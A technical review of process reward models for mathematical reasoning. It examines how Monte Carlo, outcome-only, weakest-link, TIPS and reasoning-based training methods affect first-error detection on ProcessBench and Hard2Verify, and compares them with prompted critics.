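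Despite consensus filtering, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is still lenient on PRMBench, where it recognised only 30.7% of wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues list 58.2% for a prompted GPT-4o, although GPT-4o scores only 61.9 on ProcessBench. GPT-4o may recognise PRMBench's errors more easily because it wrote them. The filter may also miss the redundant and circular steps that PRMBench counts as wrong, since rollouts seldom fail because of them. If the judge accepts these steps too, both labellers agree, and the filter keeps them as examples of correct steps.

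## Learning step verdicts from outcomes without step rollouts

The corrections described so far all follow Monte Carlo labelling in giving every step its own label before training starts. Outcome bias could come from that design or from relying on final answers, which carry no direct information about any single step. Methods that learn from final answers without labelling each step first can help show which is responsible. If they also produce PRMs that miss errors, final answers are probably the problem. If their PRMs find errors well, the problem lies more in turning each answer into a separate target for every step.

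### Outcome training on grade-school problems

In their 2022 comparison on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues reported that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels used to train it. They warned that this might be specific to the dataset.

The ORM also helped avoid bad reasoning. Human raters checked 200 right-answer solutions from each system. When a majority vote chose the solutions, 11.4% contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% when the ORM chose and 3.5% when a PRM trained on human labels chose. Checking final answers could not have lowered the rate, because all of these solutions had the right answer. The ORM and PRM figures are too close to tell apart, since the ORM's is 0.6% if both raters had to find an error and 8.3% if only one did. The PRM also started from the ORM's weights, so the two models probably had a lot in common.

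The agreement with step labels is less surprising if the ORM predicts value, the chance that the solver reaches the right answer from a given prefix. Suppose the solver succeeds 70% of the time from any sound prefix and 5% of the time from any unsound one (invented figures). A perfect value model with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts every sound prefix and rejects every unsound one, so it matches all the step labels. It matches the outcome labels on only 70% of the sound prefixes, because the other 30% end in wrong answers.

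The agreement would probably not hold on Olympiad problems, where sound prefixes often have low values and solutions with right answers contain many more wrong steps. The GSM8K result therefore shows only that outcome training can teach a model to recognise errors when problems are easy.

### Step scores from an implicit PRM

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proposed a way to get step scores from a model trained only on whole solutions. They call the result an implicit PRM. It compares two language models, one that they train and a fixed reference copy of the starting model. If π(*y*) and π_ref(*y*) are the probabilities that the two models give to a solution *y*, the solution's score is

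*r*(*y*) = *β* log[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)]

where *β* is a constant. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. To score a prefix, one computes the same ratio for the text so far. The reward for a step is the change in the prefix score that the step causes.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the prefix score *q* is a kind of average over possible endings:

*q* = *β* log E[exp(*r*/*β*)]

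Here E is the average over continuations written by the reference model. The formula holds because a full solution's ratio equals the prefix's ratio times the continuation's ratio, and the continuation's ratio averages to 1 under the reference model. They also prove that *q* lies between the average outcome reward and the highest one, which correspond to soft and hard Monte Carlo estimates. An implicit PRM therefore needs no rollouts, but its prefix score is still a value.

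The constant *β* determines which kind of estimate the score resembles. Yuan and colleagues used *β* = 0.05. At that value, scores behave much like hard labels if a right answer earns exactly one unit more than a wrong one. A prefix from which the reference model succeeds one time in ten then scores 0.88 of the way from certain failure to certain success, and one from which it succeeds one time in a hundred scores 0.77.

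The method takes little computation. They estimate that collecting Math-Shepherd's rollout labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Their implicit PRMs, trained on about 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, beat their own version of Math-Shepherd at best-of-N. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. That makes sense if both sources of supervision estimate value, because the extra labels would add little new information.

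On ProcessBench, however, the two EurusPRM models, which use this approach, do poorly. Zhang and colleagues report average F1 scores of 31.2 and 31.3, and find that the models often give their lowest score to the final step. The first model passes only 42.0% of the correct GSM8K solutions and 19.8% of the correct OlympiadBench ones. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list higher scores for the same models, 34.5 and 46.6. The difference may come from how each group turned the models' step scores into verdicts, since a log ratio has no obvious cut-off. Fan, Cong and colleagues also note that the second model learned partly from a stronger model's judgements, so it doesn't test outcome labels alone.

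Jia and colleagues blame the use of summed step scores to score a solution. Training on a solution with a wrong answer then pushes every step's score down by the same amount, much as labeling every step with the final result does.

### Learning which prefix to blame

*The Weakest Link Tells It All*, by Jia and colleagues, treats a solution as a bag of prefixes. A prefix is bad if it contains an error, and the bag is bad if any prefix in it is bad. This approach is called multiple instance learning, and a typical use is locating a tumour in a large slide image when the only label is that the patient has cancer.

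The PRM gives each prefix *t* a probability *p*(*t*) of containing an error, then combines these into one probability for the whole solution. Training compares only this combined probability with whether the final answer is wrong, so individual steps have no targets of their own.

When Jia and colleagues combined the probabilities in the obvious way, by taking the highest, the PRM quickly turned into an outcome verifier. On wrong solutions, its error probabilities stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so a model can fit every label by judging that prefix alone. Removing the step targets therefore does not by itself remove outcome bias.

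They replaced the maximum with a weighted average, in which prefixes that look worse count for more:

*P* = Σ *w*(*t*)*p*(*t*), where *w*(*t*) = exp(*p*(*t*)/*α*)/Σ exp(*p*(*j*)/*α*)

A small *α* brings *P* close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to the plain average. For a wrong solution with four steps and *α* = 1, *P* is 0.48 if the PRM flags only the last prefix, with probability 1, 0.73 if it flags the last two, and 0.89 if it flags the last three. Flagging the error early therefore lowers the loss on wrong solutions. The model doesn't learn to flag everything because the same kinds of prefix also occur in solutions with right answers, where any flag increases the loss.

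Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough *α*, the loss is lowest when the PRM labels every prefix correctly. The proof assumes that an answer is right exactly when every step is, and that correct prefixes appear often enough in right-answer solutions. Under those assumptions, a prefix is good if some right-answer solution passes through it. A hard Monte Carlo label would converge to the same verdict with unlimited rollouts from the model that wrote the solutions. So the two methods have the same ideal target, and both label a wrong step good if it leads to a right answer.

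They differ in practice because Monte Carlo labelling uses a handful of rollouts to decide which step is at fault before training, and the PRM is then trained to reproduce that decision. With the weakest-link method, the step the PRM marks as faulty can change during training as it learns from other solutions. To compare the two, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the Math-Shepherd solutions, either with the Monte Carlo labels or with only the final results. Each cell gives the percentage of first errors found, followed by the percentage of correct solutions passed.

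| Training method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo hard labels | 42.5 / 97.4 | 18.5 / 96.3 | 6.8 / 93.8 | 4.2 / 91.3 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 51.2 / 40.4 | 41.1 / 32.5 | 26.8 / 20.9 | 24.1 / 26.1 | 32.5 |
| Weakest link | 51.2 / 91.7 | 33.4 / 90.6 | 15.4 / 86.1 | 11.3 / 84.6 | 40.2 |

The PRM did worse with rollout labels than with no step labels. The gap was larger with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model, which scored 37.6 without step labels and 21.8 with rollout labels. Jia and colleagues chose *α* = 1 by its score on the MATH part of ProcessBench with the Qwen model, but this doesn't explain the result, because on the other three parts the Qwen model averages 37.3 with the weakest-link method and 26.7 with Monte Carlo labels.

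PQM, another baseline PRM, also used the Monte Carlo labels, but its loss only trained it to rank steps before the estimated error above those after it. It scored 38.1 with the Qwen model, closing most of the gap to the weakest-link result. Some of that gain may come from its cut-off, which the team tuned on MATH, while the ordinary Monte Carlo PRM had no such tuning. Still, the result suggests that much of the damage comes from training the PRM to reproduce a yes-or-no label at each step, and less from the rollouts themselves.

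The weakest-link PRM is still poor on hard problems, finding about one in nine first errors in Omni-MATH solutions. An experiment by Jia and colleagues helps to explain why. They took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K and kept only the information about whether each solution contained any error. A PRM trained this way from Qwen3-4B, with *α* = 0.2, scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, nearly as well as one trained on the full step labels. In a similar test on MMLU-Pro-CoT, which covers subjects from physics to law, the F1 was 46.0 without the step labels and 49.5 with them. Labels showing where the errors were added little, provided that the label for the whole solution was correct. A final answer is a worse label because it can be right when a step is wrong.

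The size of this effect is uncertain. When the team replaced 20% of the error-free PRM800K solutions with flawed ones and labelled them correct, F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But they didn't restrict the replacements to solutions with right answers. Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step probably favour certain kinds of error, such as a missing justification, and a model could learn to accept those errors consistently. The share of such solutions is also higher than 20% on Olympiad problems.

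### Passing the outcome back through the steps

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares the two ways of using an outcome more directly. Its PRM tracks the probability *g* that the reasoning so far has no unresolved error. At each step it predicts a probability *b* that the step breaks sound reasoning and a probability *c* that it repairs unsound reasoning, and then updates

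*g*(*t*) = *g*(*t* − 1)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *g*(*t* − 1))*c*

starting from *g* = 1. The outcome label applies only to *g* after the last step. Since that number depends on every earlier update, the training signal can reach the steps that caused the failure. The repair term also lets a solution recover from an early mistake, which the weakest-link rule forbids.

With outcome labels alone, this PRM scored 56.2 on ProcessBench. An outcome-supervised value model, which copies the solution's outcome label to every step, scored 37.6. Both used Qwen3 models, but the paper describes the value model's training data in less detail than the PRM's. The outcome labels were also cleaner than usual, because another reward model helped filter out doubtful solutions. The 19-point gap is therefore more suggestive than conclusive.

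A standard PRM trained on a fifth of PRM800K's step labels scored 56.6. Adding outcome labels at the last step only, without propagation, raised the score to 61.5, and the full method reached 65.8. Final answers therefore improved a step verifier when they were used to label only the last step, where they are correct by definition.

It is less clear how far back the signal travels. In the trained model, the median effect of one step's *g* on the next is 0.09, and at that rate less than 1% of the final signal would reach the step two places back. Some steps pass on much more, and blocking the signal entirely lowered performance by four points. But the model may learn mostly by scoring complete solutions and then scoring shorter ones the same way.

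### Rewarding a written review for its verdict

Fan and colleagues get far better results by having the verifier reason in writing. Their method, TIPS, works as follows:

1. Give a language model a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs.
2. Have it write a review, then a label for each paragraph, and then a verdict on whether the final answer is correct.
3. Reward the review with 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The paragraph labels don't affect the reward.
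4. Sample several reviews of the same solution, subtract their average reward from each one's reward, and make every token in the better reviews more likely.

For example, if six of eight reviews reach the right verdict, those six each get 0.25 and the other two each get −0.75. The paragraph labels get the same score as the review they appear in because they are part of its text. Fan and colleagues reason that reviews that check the steps accurately will reach the right verdict more often, so training should make accurate checking more common.

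Training on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's ProcessBench score from 63.8 to 77.7. It raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the version that reasons at length, from 60.3 to 85.2, which is above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's 78.3 and close to o1-mini's 87.9. An implicit PRM built on the Instruct model scored 26.7 when trained on 3,200 solutions and 41.5 when trained on 197,000, both well below the same model's score with only a prompt.

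Better mathematical ability doesn't fully explain the improvement, since TIPS left the Instruct model's accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition unchanged. Training the model to solve problems instead raised that accuracy from 53.3% to 55.8% but slightly lowered its ProcessBench score, to 62.8. Two annotators read 60 of the Instruct model's reviews and found that it had located the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38.

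Fan and colleagues support their reasoning with a bound from information theory. Let *Y* be the true step labels, *D* the outcome, *Z* the written review, and *R* what the model has worked out before it starts writing. Then

I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H(*e*) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

The left side is how much information the review contains about the step labels. The terms on the right are the uncertainty in the outcome before the review, the uncertainty corresponding to the verdict's error rate *e*, and the uncertainty in the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. The review must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess beforehand, the verdict is usually right, and the outcome is closely tied to the step labels.

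The last condition weakens as problems get harder, and ProcessBench's counts show roughly how much. Half of its sampled solutions have right answers, so the outcome starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether a solution contains an error reduces that to 0.11 bits on GSM8K, 0.37 on MATH and 0.70 on Omni-MATH. Full step labels might reduce it further, but if they didn't, a verifier with a 10% error rate, which loses another 0.47 bits, would have no guarantee on Omni-MATH. The Thinking model still scores 80.0 there, so the bound alone can't explain its success.

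Whether a model learns to judge steps from outcome rewards probably depends on what it could already do. Both Qwen3 models could find errors before training, and the reward made them do it more reliably. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome accuracy rose quickly while ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model had found a shortcut to the verdict that didn't require careful step labels. Outcome bias can therefore develop in a reasoning verifier too. A version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept improving on both measures.

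The group also tried training the Instruct model to output labels without writing a review. ProcessBench F1 rose by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with the review. This shows that writing the review matters. It doesn't show that a model without one learns to judge answers instead of steps, because the model's outcome accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Its outputs hardly varied between samples, so there was little for the training to reward.

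First-error accuracy improved less on agent tasks, such as searching for information or calling software tools, with gains of 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. Agents often fail by leaving something out, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

### Training without answers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also does without final answers. The method scores a guess about where the first error is by inserting a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the suspected one, then adding up the log probabilities a language model gives those signs. It scores about 13 solutions together in one text, so that earlier verdicts serve as examples for later ones. A PRM then learns to pick the error positions that score highest. The scoring needed a correction, because the language model also gave high probabilities when every solution had the same verdict.

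With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both scorer and base model, the PRM scored 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. It averaged 48.4, compared with 37.2 when the same model judged each solution separately. The PRM had no training labels, so it can't have learned to predict final answers from them.

The share of correct solutions that the unsupervised PRM passes falls from 89% on GSM8K to 48% on Omni-MATH. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels show a similar decline, which is consistent with them predicting value. But the unsupervised PRM's decline shows that false alarms can increase with difficulty for other reasons, perhaps because the model can't follow harder arguments and flags them as errors. The decline is good evidence of outcome bias only if relabeling the same solutions removes it, as the judging model's labels did for Zhang and colleagues.

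### What the alternatives imply about the cause

Training a PRM only on final answers doesn't force it to judge steps by their outcome. With the same base model and solutions, the weakest-link method found more errors than Monte Carlo labels did, although it used less information. TIPS did much better still with a reward that depended only on the final verdict. Much of the outcome bias therefore comes from giving each step a target that depends on what happens after it, because the PRM can then fit its labels only by predicting the future.

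But training on final-answer labels doesn't rule out outcome bias either. A model can fit those labels equally well by checking every step or by only recognising good answers. Implicit PRMs, the version of the weakest-link method that used the maximum, and TIPS with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were all trained only on outcome labels, and none became a reliable step verifier. Something else has to favour checking the steps, such as a loss that spreads the blame over several prefixes or a model that already reviews solutions step by step.

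None of the outcome-trained methods solves the separate problem of solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The weakest-link method labels these solutions as error-free. TIPS allows a review to mark a paragraph wrong and still accept the final answer, but a review loses its reward if it finds the error and concludes that the answer must also be wrong. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues report how often their verifiers find the first error in these solutions, so some of the bias may remain despite the higher average scores.

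## Why prompted reasoning models locate first errors better

Outcome bias is one reason a PRM might find fewer first errors than a prompted reasoning model. But the reasoning models in these comparisons are usually larger and better at mathematics, and they work through a solution in writing before judging it. The PRM's labels may also suit only the kind of solutions it was trained on. Few experiments vary just one of these factors, but together the experiments rule out some simple explanations.

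### The gap on two benchmarks

When Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in 2024, the five open PRMs they tested had average F1 scores between 26.6 and 42.1. Among the prompted critics, o1-mini scored 87.9 and the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 61.9. The PRMs fell furthest behind on hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B, the best of the five, trailed o1-mini by 22 points on GSM8K and by 61 on Omni-MATH.

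The figure for QwQ-32B-Preview comes from a majority vote over eight reviews of each solution, while a PRM evaluates each solution once. With a single review per solution, QwQ's four F1 scores average 49.1. On Omni-MATH, voting raised the share of first errors it found from 29.5% to 55.7%, and the share of correct solutions it accepted from 41.9% to 68.0%. The score for o1-mini comes from a single review, so it is the fairer comparison with a PRM.

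PRMs have since closed much of the gap. The two trained on consensus-filtered labels score 73.5 and 78.3. *GPRM* (Zhang et al., November 2026) reports 74.3 and 75.8 for PRMs with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the strongest critic it lists is still o1-mini. *LSR-Ben* reports 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash, which is no higher than o1-mini's score, perhaps because ProcessBench leaves little room for higher scores. PRMs trained only on Monte Carlo labels still do badly. One in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* averaged 27.7.

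In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) set the same task on harder problems. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent Olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended, and kept 200 of the solutions. Experts then spent over 500 hours labelling the steps. The table gives F1 scores for finding the first error, calculated as in ProcessBench.

| Model | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
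|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning critic | not reported | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning critic | not reported | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Critic without long reasoning | not reported | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critic without long reasoning | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Critic without long reasoning | 58.0 | 2.5 |

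GPT-5 leads the best PRM by 32 points, but that PRM beats all three critics in the table that don't reason at length. Reasoning models therefore have an advantage on these problems that prompted models in general don't share. Some smaller reasoning models also lack it. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 26.8 with its thinking mode on.

### Prompting, size and mathematical ability

Small prompted models have no advantage over PRMs of the same size. Zheng and colleagues prompted six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which averaged 14.8 even with voting. The four open PRMs of that size averaged 32.2. The nine open critics that beat Skywork-PRM-7B all have at least 14 billion parameters. Much of the early evidence that critics outperform PRMs therefore compares large critics with small PRMs.

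The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, because several groups have built PRMs on it. With only a prompt, it scored 19.9. After training on Monte Carlo labels, it scored 28.9 or 40.1, depending on the dataset, and after training on human labels it scored 56.5. The prompted version approves nearly everything. On Omni-MATH, it located 6.9% of first errors and passed 88.0% of the correct solutions. A PRM with outcome bias can show the same leniency, but the prompted model had no training on step labels, so we can't determine the cause of a low rate of found errors from the rate alone.

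Among critics without special training, larger models score much higher. With voting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 32.6 and the 72-billion-parameter version scores 61.2. The same increase in size adds only five points for the consensus-filtered PRMs. A reasoning critic doesn't need to be large, since the four-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues trained with TIPS reached 85.2. Size alone therefore can't explain why o1-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, does so much better than PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

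Skill at solving problems doesn't translate directly into skill at finding errors, though it is a more plausible explanation. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists the share of a 500-problem MATH subset that various models solve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves 83.6% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 75.5%, yet the general model is the better critic by 13 points. QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini solve almost the same share, 90.6% and 90.0%, but o1-mini is well ahead as a critic. o1-mini also solves more of the problems in some harder sets, but that difference is small compared with the difference in finding errors.

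Pandit and colleagues found that critics that are better at solving very hard problems generally rank higher on their benchmark. The weaker critics failed by marking almost every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier needs some minimum level of solving ability, which fits both sets of results. A model has little chance of finding the flaw in an Olympiad argument it can't follow, and even a model that can follow the argument may not look for flaws.

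### Solutions from unfamiliar models

Besides errors hidden in solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues offered two explanations for the weak performance of open PRMs. The first is that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels may fail on solutions from models not represented in its training data, such as the twelve that generated ProcessBench's solutions.

The results for human labels are evidence against a simple version of this explanation. OpenAI's models generated the solutions in PRM800K, while Qwen and LLaMA models generated those in ProcessBench. The PRM trained on PRM800K still did far better on ProcessBench than the one trained on 860,000 Qwen2-Math solutions with Monte Carlo labels, even though the Qwen2-Math models are closely related to several of the models used for the benchmark. If unfamiliar solutions were the main problem, the PRM trained on Qwen2-Math solutions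 should have done better.

A narrower version of this explanation is still plausible. A PRM that learned one completer's success rates could be misled by solutions from models with different strengths. But this can only happen if the PRM estimates value, so it is a consequence of outcome bias rather than an alternative explanation.

Results on Hard2Verify support the same conclusion. Its solutions come from much stronger models than those in ProcessBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 41 points lower on it than on ProcessBench. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which weren't trained on step labels tied to particular solutions, drop even more, by 45 and 56 points. The harder problems and subtler errors seem to affect both PRMs and prompted models.

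A badly chosen cut-off between good and bad scores explains little of the gap. For the two Skywork PRMs, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K and used it for every problem set. When they chose the best cut-off for each set, the average for Skywork-PRM-7B rose only from 42.1 to about 43.9.

### More reasoning from the same model

The second explanation from Zheng and colleagues is that critics can "think" more before they judge each step. To test it, one can keep a model fixed and change only how much it writes. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) did this on ProcessBench in three ways:

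- The model reviews the whole solution once and names the first wrong step.
- It writes eight such reviews, and the majority decides.
- It judges each step in a separate review, given only the problem and the solution up to that step. The first step it rejects is the predicted error.

Solutions in ProcessBench average 7.56 steps, so the last two methods use about the same amount of compute. The team also combined them by taking a majority vote on each step.

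| Model | One review | Vote over eight reviews | Each step separately | Each step separately, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.0 | not reported | 60.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

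Every model improved when it wrote more. The four reasoning models gained 7 to 32 points between one review and the combined method. The weights are the same across each row, so differences in size, knowledge or training labels can't explain the gains.

Prompted critics evidently don't need to see later steps to locate first errors on this benchmark. They normally read the whole solution, including the final answer, while a PRM judges each step from the prefix alone, so hindsight could make the critic's task easier. But in the table, judging each step from its prefix worked better than voting over reviews of the whole solution, with about the same compute. Later steps may matter more for solutions that backtrack.

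Step-by-step checking requires more verdicts, which gives the model more chances to reject a correct step. This may be why the larger DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K fell from 83.9 to 80.3 while its scores on the three harder sets rose.

The two DeepSeek models in the table are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. The smaller one started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as did Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. With one review per solution, the instruct model averages 17.3 and the reasoning model 54.5. At 32 billion parameters, the corresponding scores are 45.0 and 75.5. Training a model to reason at length is therefore associated with gains of 30 points or more at a fixed size, although this training also makes the model better at mathematics.

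A single review from the smaller reasoning model scores 54.5, slightly below the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels and far below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The reasoning model matches Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B only when it judges each step separately and votes over several samples. If each vote used eight samples, that takes about 60 written reviews per solution, whereas the PRM needs one pass over the solution and generates no text.

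Pandit and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning more directly, using models with adjustable reasoning effort. They measured F1 for labelling every step as correct or incorrect. Moving from low to high effort raised the F1 of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, from 61.5 to 74.6, and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's F1 rose by 12% relative to its score at low effort.

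Voting had almost no effect on Hard2Verify. The majority of up to 16 low-effort reviews from gpt-oss-20B did no better than a single review. Voting did help on ProcessBench, but the gain was only 2.3 points for the two 32-billion-parameter models whose single reviews were already reliable. Voting corrects mistakes that vary from one review to the next, but it can't find an error that every low-effort review misses, and the errors in Hard2Verify are probably more often of that kind.

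The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model locates the first error. On Hard2Verify, asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first rejected step as the answer raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. A ten-point difference between critics can therefore come from the prompt.

Reasoning has helped less outside mathematics. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find wrong steps in the work of tool-using agents, turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its first-error accuracy by 5.3 points, but GPT-5.2-Chat did much better than its thinking counterpart on the parts with many turns of tool use. Reasoning probably helps most when checking a step requires a calculation or a deduction, as it nearly always does in ProcessBench.

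### PRMs that write before they score

The experiments above vary the amount of reasoning in models that were not trained on step labels. Measuring what reasoning adds to a PRM would require training two PRMs on the same labels and letting only one write an analysis before its verdict.

She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, come close. They gave PRM800K steps to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, asked it for an analysis and a verdict, and kept only the analyses whose verdict matched the human label. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to write such analyses. In a second stage, the model learned to prefer analyses that reached the human verdict over those that didn't. The ordinary PRM built on the same model and the same human labels scores 56.5. R-PRM scored 65.2 after the first stage and 70.4 after the second. (She and colleagues give the first gain as 6.7 points because their table lists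 the ordinary PRM's average as 58.5, but its four scores average 56.5, which makes the gain 8.7.)

Reasoning accounts for only part of the 14 points, because the analyses contain some of the knowledge of a model ten times larger and R-PRM averages ten sampled analyses for every step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the share of first errors found rose from about 42% to 65%, but the share of correct solutions passed fell from about 90% to 77%. On OlympiadBench, the share of correct solutions passed fell from 87.3% to 67.8%. R-PRM's labels come from people, so Monte Carlo labelling can't have caused these extra false alarms on hard problems.

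GenPRM-7B also writes its reasoning first. Its strengths differ from those of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which gives scores directly, but the two perform almost the same, at 74.3 and 73.5 respectively, according to the *GPRM* paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, direct scores | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, written reasoning | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 |

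GenPRM is nine points behind on grade-school problems and seven points ahead on Omni-MATH. This is what one would expect if the steps need reasoning to judge only in harder problems, but the evidence is only suggestive because the models' training data differ. GPRM's results can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because it also takes the later steps and its own earlier verdicts as input and was trained on a stronger teacher model's analyses.

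Written reasoning may also let a PRM learn from fewer labels. Khalifa and colleagues' ThinkPRM, which writes long chains of thought, can match or beat direct-scoring PRMs trained on many more step labels, according to a summary by Rahman and colleagues.

Rahman and colleagues' own experiment is the most tightly controlled, and its result is different. They had Qwen3-32B verify about 64,000 solutions step by step, then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the results. One version learned to output only the verdicts, and the other learned to write the verifier's explanation before each verdict. They compared six ways of producing the labels, five of which appear in the table.

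| How Qwen3-32B produced the labels | Verdicts only | Explanations and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Verification with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote of 16 on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote of 16, then a critique and revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote of 16 on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The version without explanations did better in all five cases, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Writing an explanation before judging is evidently not enough by itself. Rahman and colleagues point out that the base model was not a reasoning model. It learned by imitating explanations, and may have picked up their form without learning to check anything. The explanations did help when the team used the PRMs as rewards for training another model, which averaged 41.1% on three test sets with the explaining PRM and 34.0% with the other.

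Better labels, however, helped both versions. Voting on each step raised the scores by 3.6 and 5.9 points over a single verification by the same model. Rahman and colleagues say that the reference answer biased the verifier's judgement of the steps towards the outcome. Labels made with the reference answer were still better than labels from a single verification without it, so knowing the answer apparently helped overall.

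In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite combination of written reasoning and labels from rollouts. Their judge reads a problem, the solution so far and the next piece of reasoning, then writes an analysis and a verdict. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the Monte Carlo label and 0 otherwise. Some labels are based on the success rate after the piece, and others on how much the piece changed that rate. They also discarded some positive examples to balance the data, because 70.2% of the labels in one set were positive and the judge could earn a high reward by approving most steps.

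They report that this judge classified steps much better than PRMs trained in the ordinary way to output a label. Monte Carlo labels therefore don't prevent a reasoning model from learning to check steps. Wrong steps tend to lower the success rate, so a written check of whether the step is right will often predict the label. Training can thus reward real checking even though the label doesn't directly measure whether the step is right. TIPS worked in a similar way with rewards for the final verdict.

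Xiong and colleagues also found that training the judge to imitate written analyses stopped helping early, while reinforcement learning kept improving it. The early plateau from imitation may explain the disappointing result in *ScalePRM*. R-PRM did gain from imitation, but it learned only from analyses that agreed with a human, and it sampled ten analyses per step.

### How much of the gap outcome bias explains

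One can estimate the contribution of outcome bias by asking how far better labels move a PRM towards o1-mini. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo solutions scored 40.1, which leaves a gap of 47.8 points. If other labels raise the score to *s*, the share of the gap they close is

(*s* − 40.1) / (87.9 − 40.1)

The table applies this formula to three PRMs with the same seven-billion-parameter base model, and also within each problem set. A negative share means the score fell.

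| Labels used instead | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging model, same solutions | −68% | 5% | 29% | 26% | 13% |
| Human, PRM800K | −30% | 37% | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Consensus filtering, larger set | 44% | 73% | 71% | 74% | 70% |

The first row comes from the best-controlled comparison, but its estimate could be too low because the judging model makes many mistakes, or too high because the labels pass on some of a larger model's skill. The second and third rows are poorer estimates of outcome bias because the training solutions changed along with the labels. The third row does show how well a PRM can do without writing any reasoning.

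Outcome bias explains much less of the gap if it is defined more strictly, as leniency towards solutions with right final answers. The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd labels found errors less often in these solutions than in those with wrong answers. If it had found them equally often in right-answer solutions, its average F1 would have been about 30.9 instead of 28.9, which closes only about two points of its 59-point gap. Most of the harm from Monte Carlo labels must therefore come in other ways, such as accepting steps that a completer can repair, which also happens in solutions with wrong answers.

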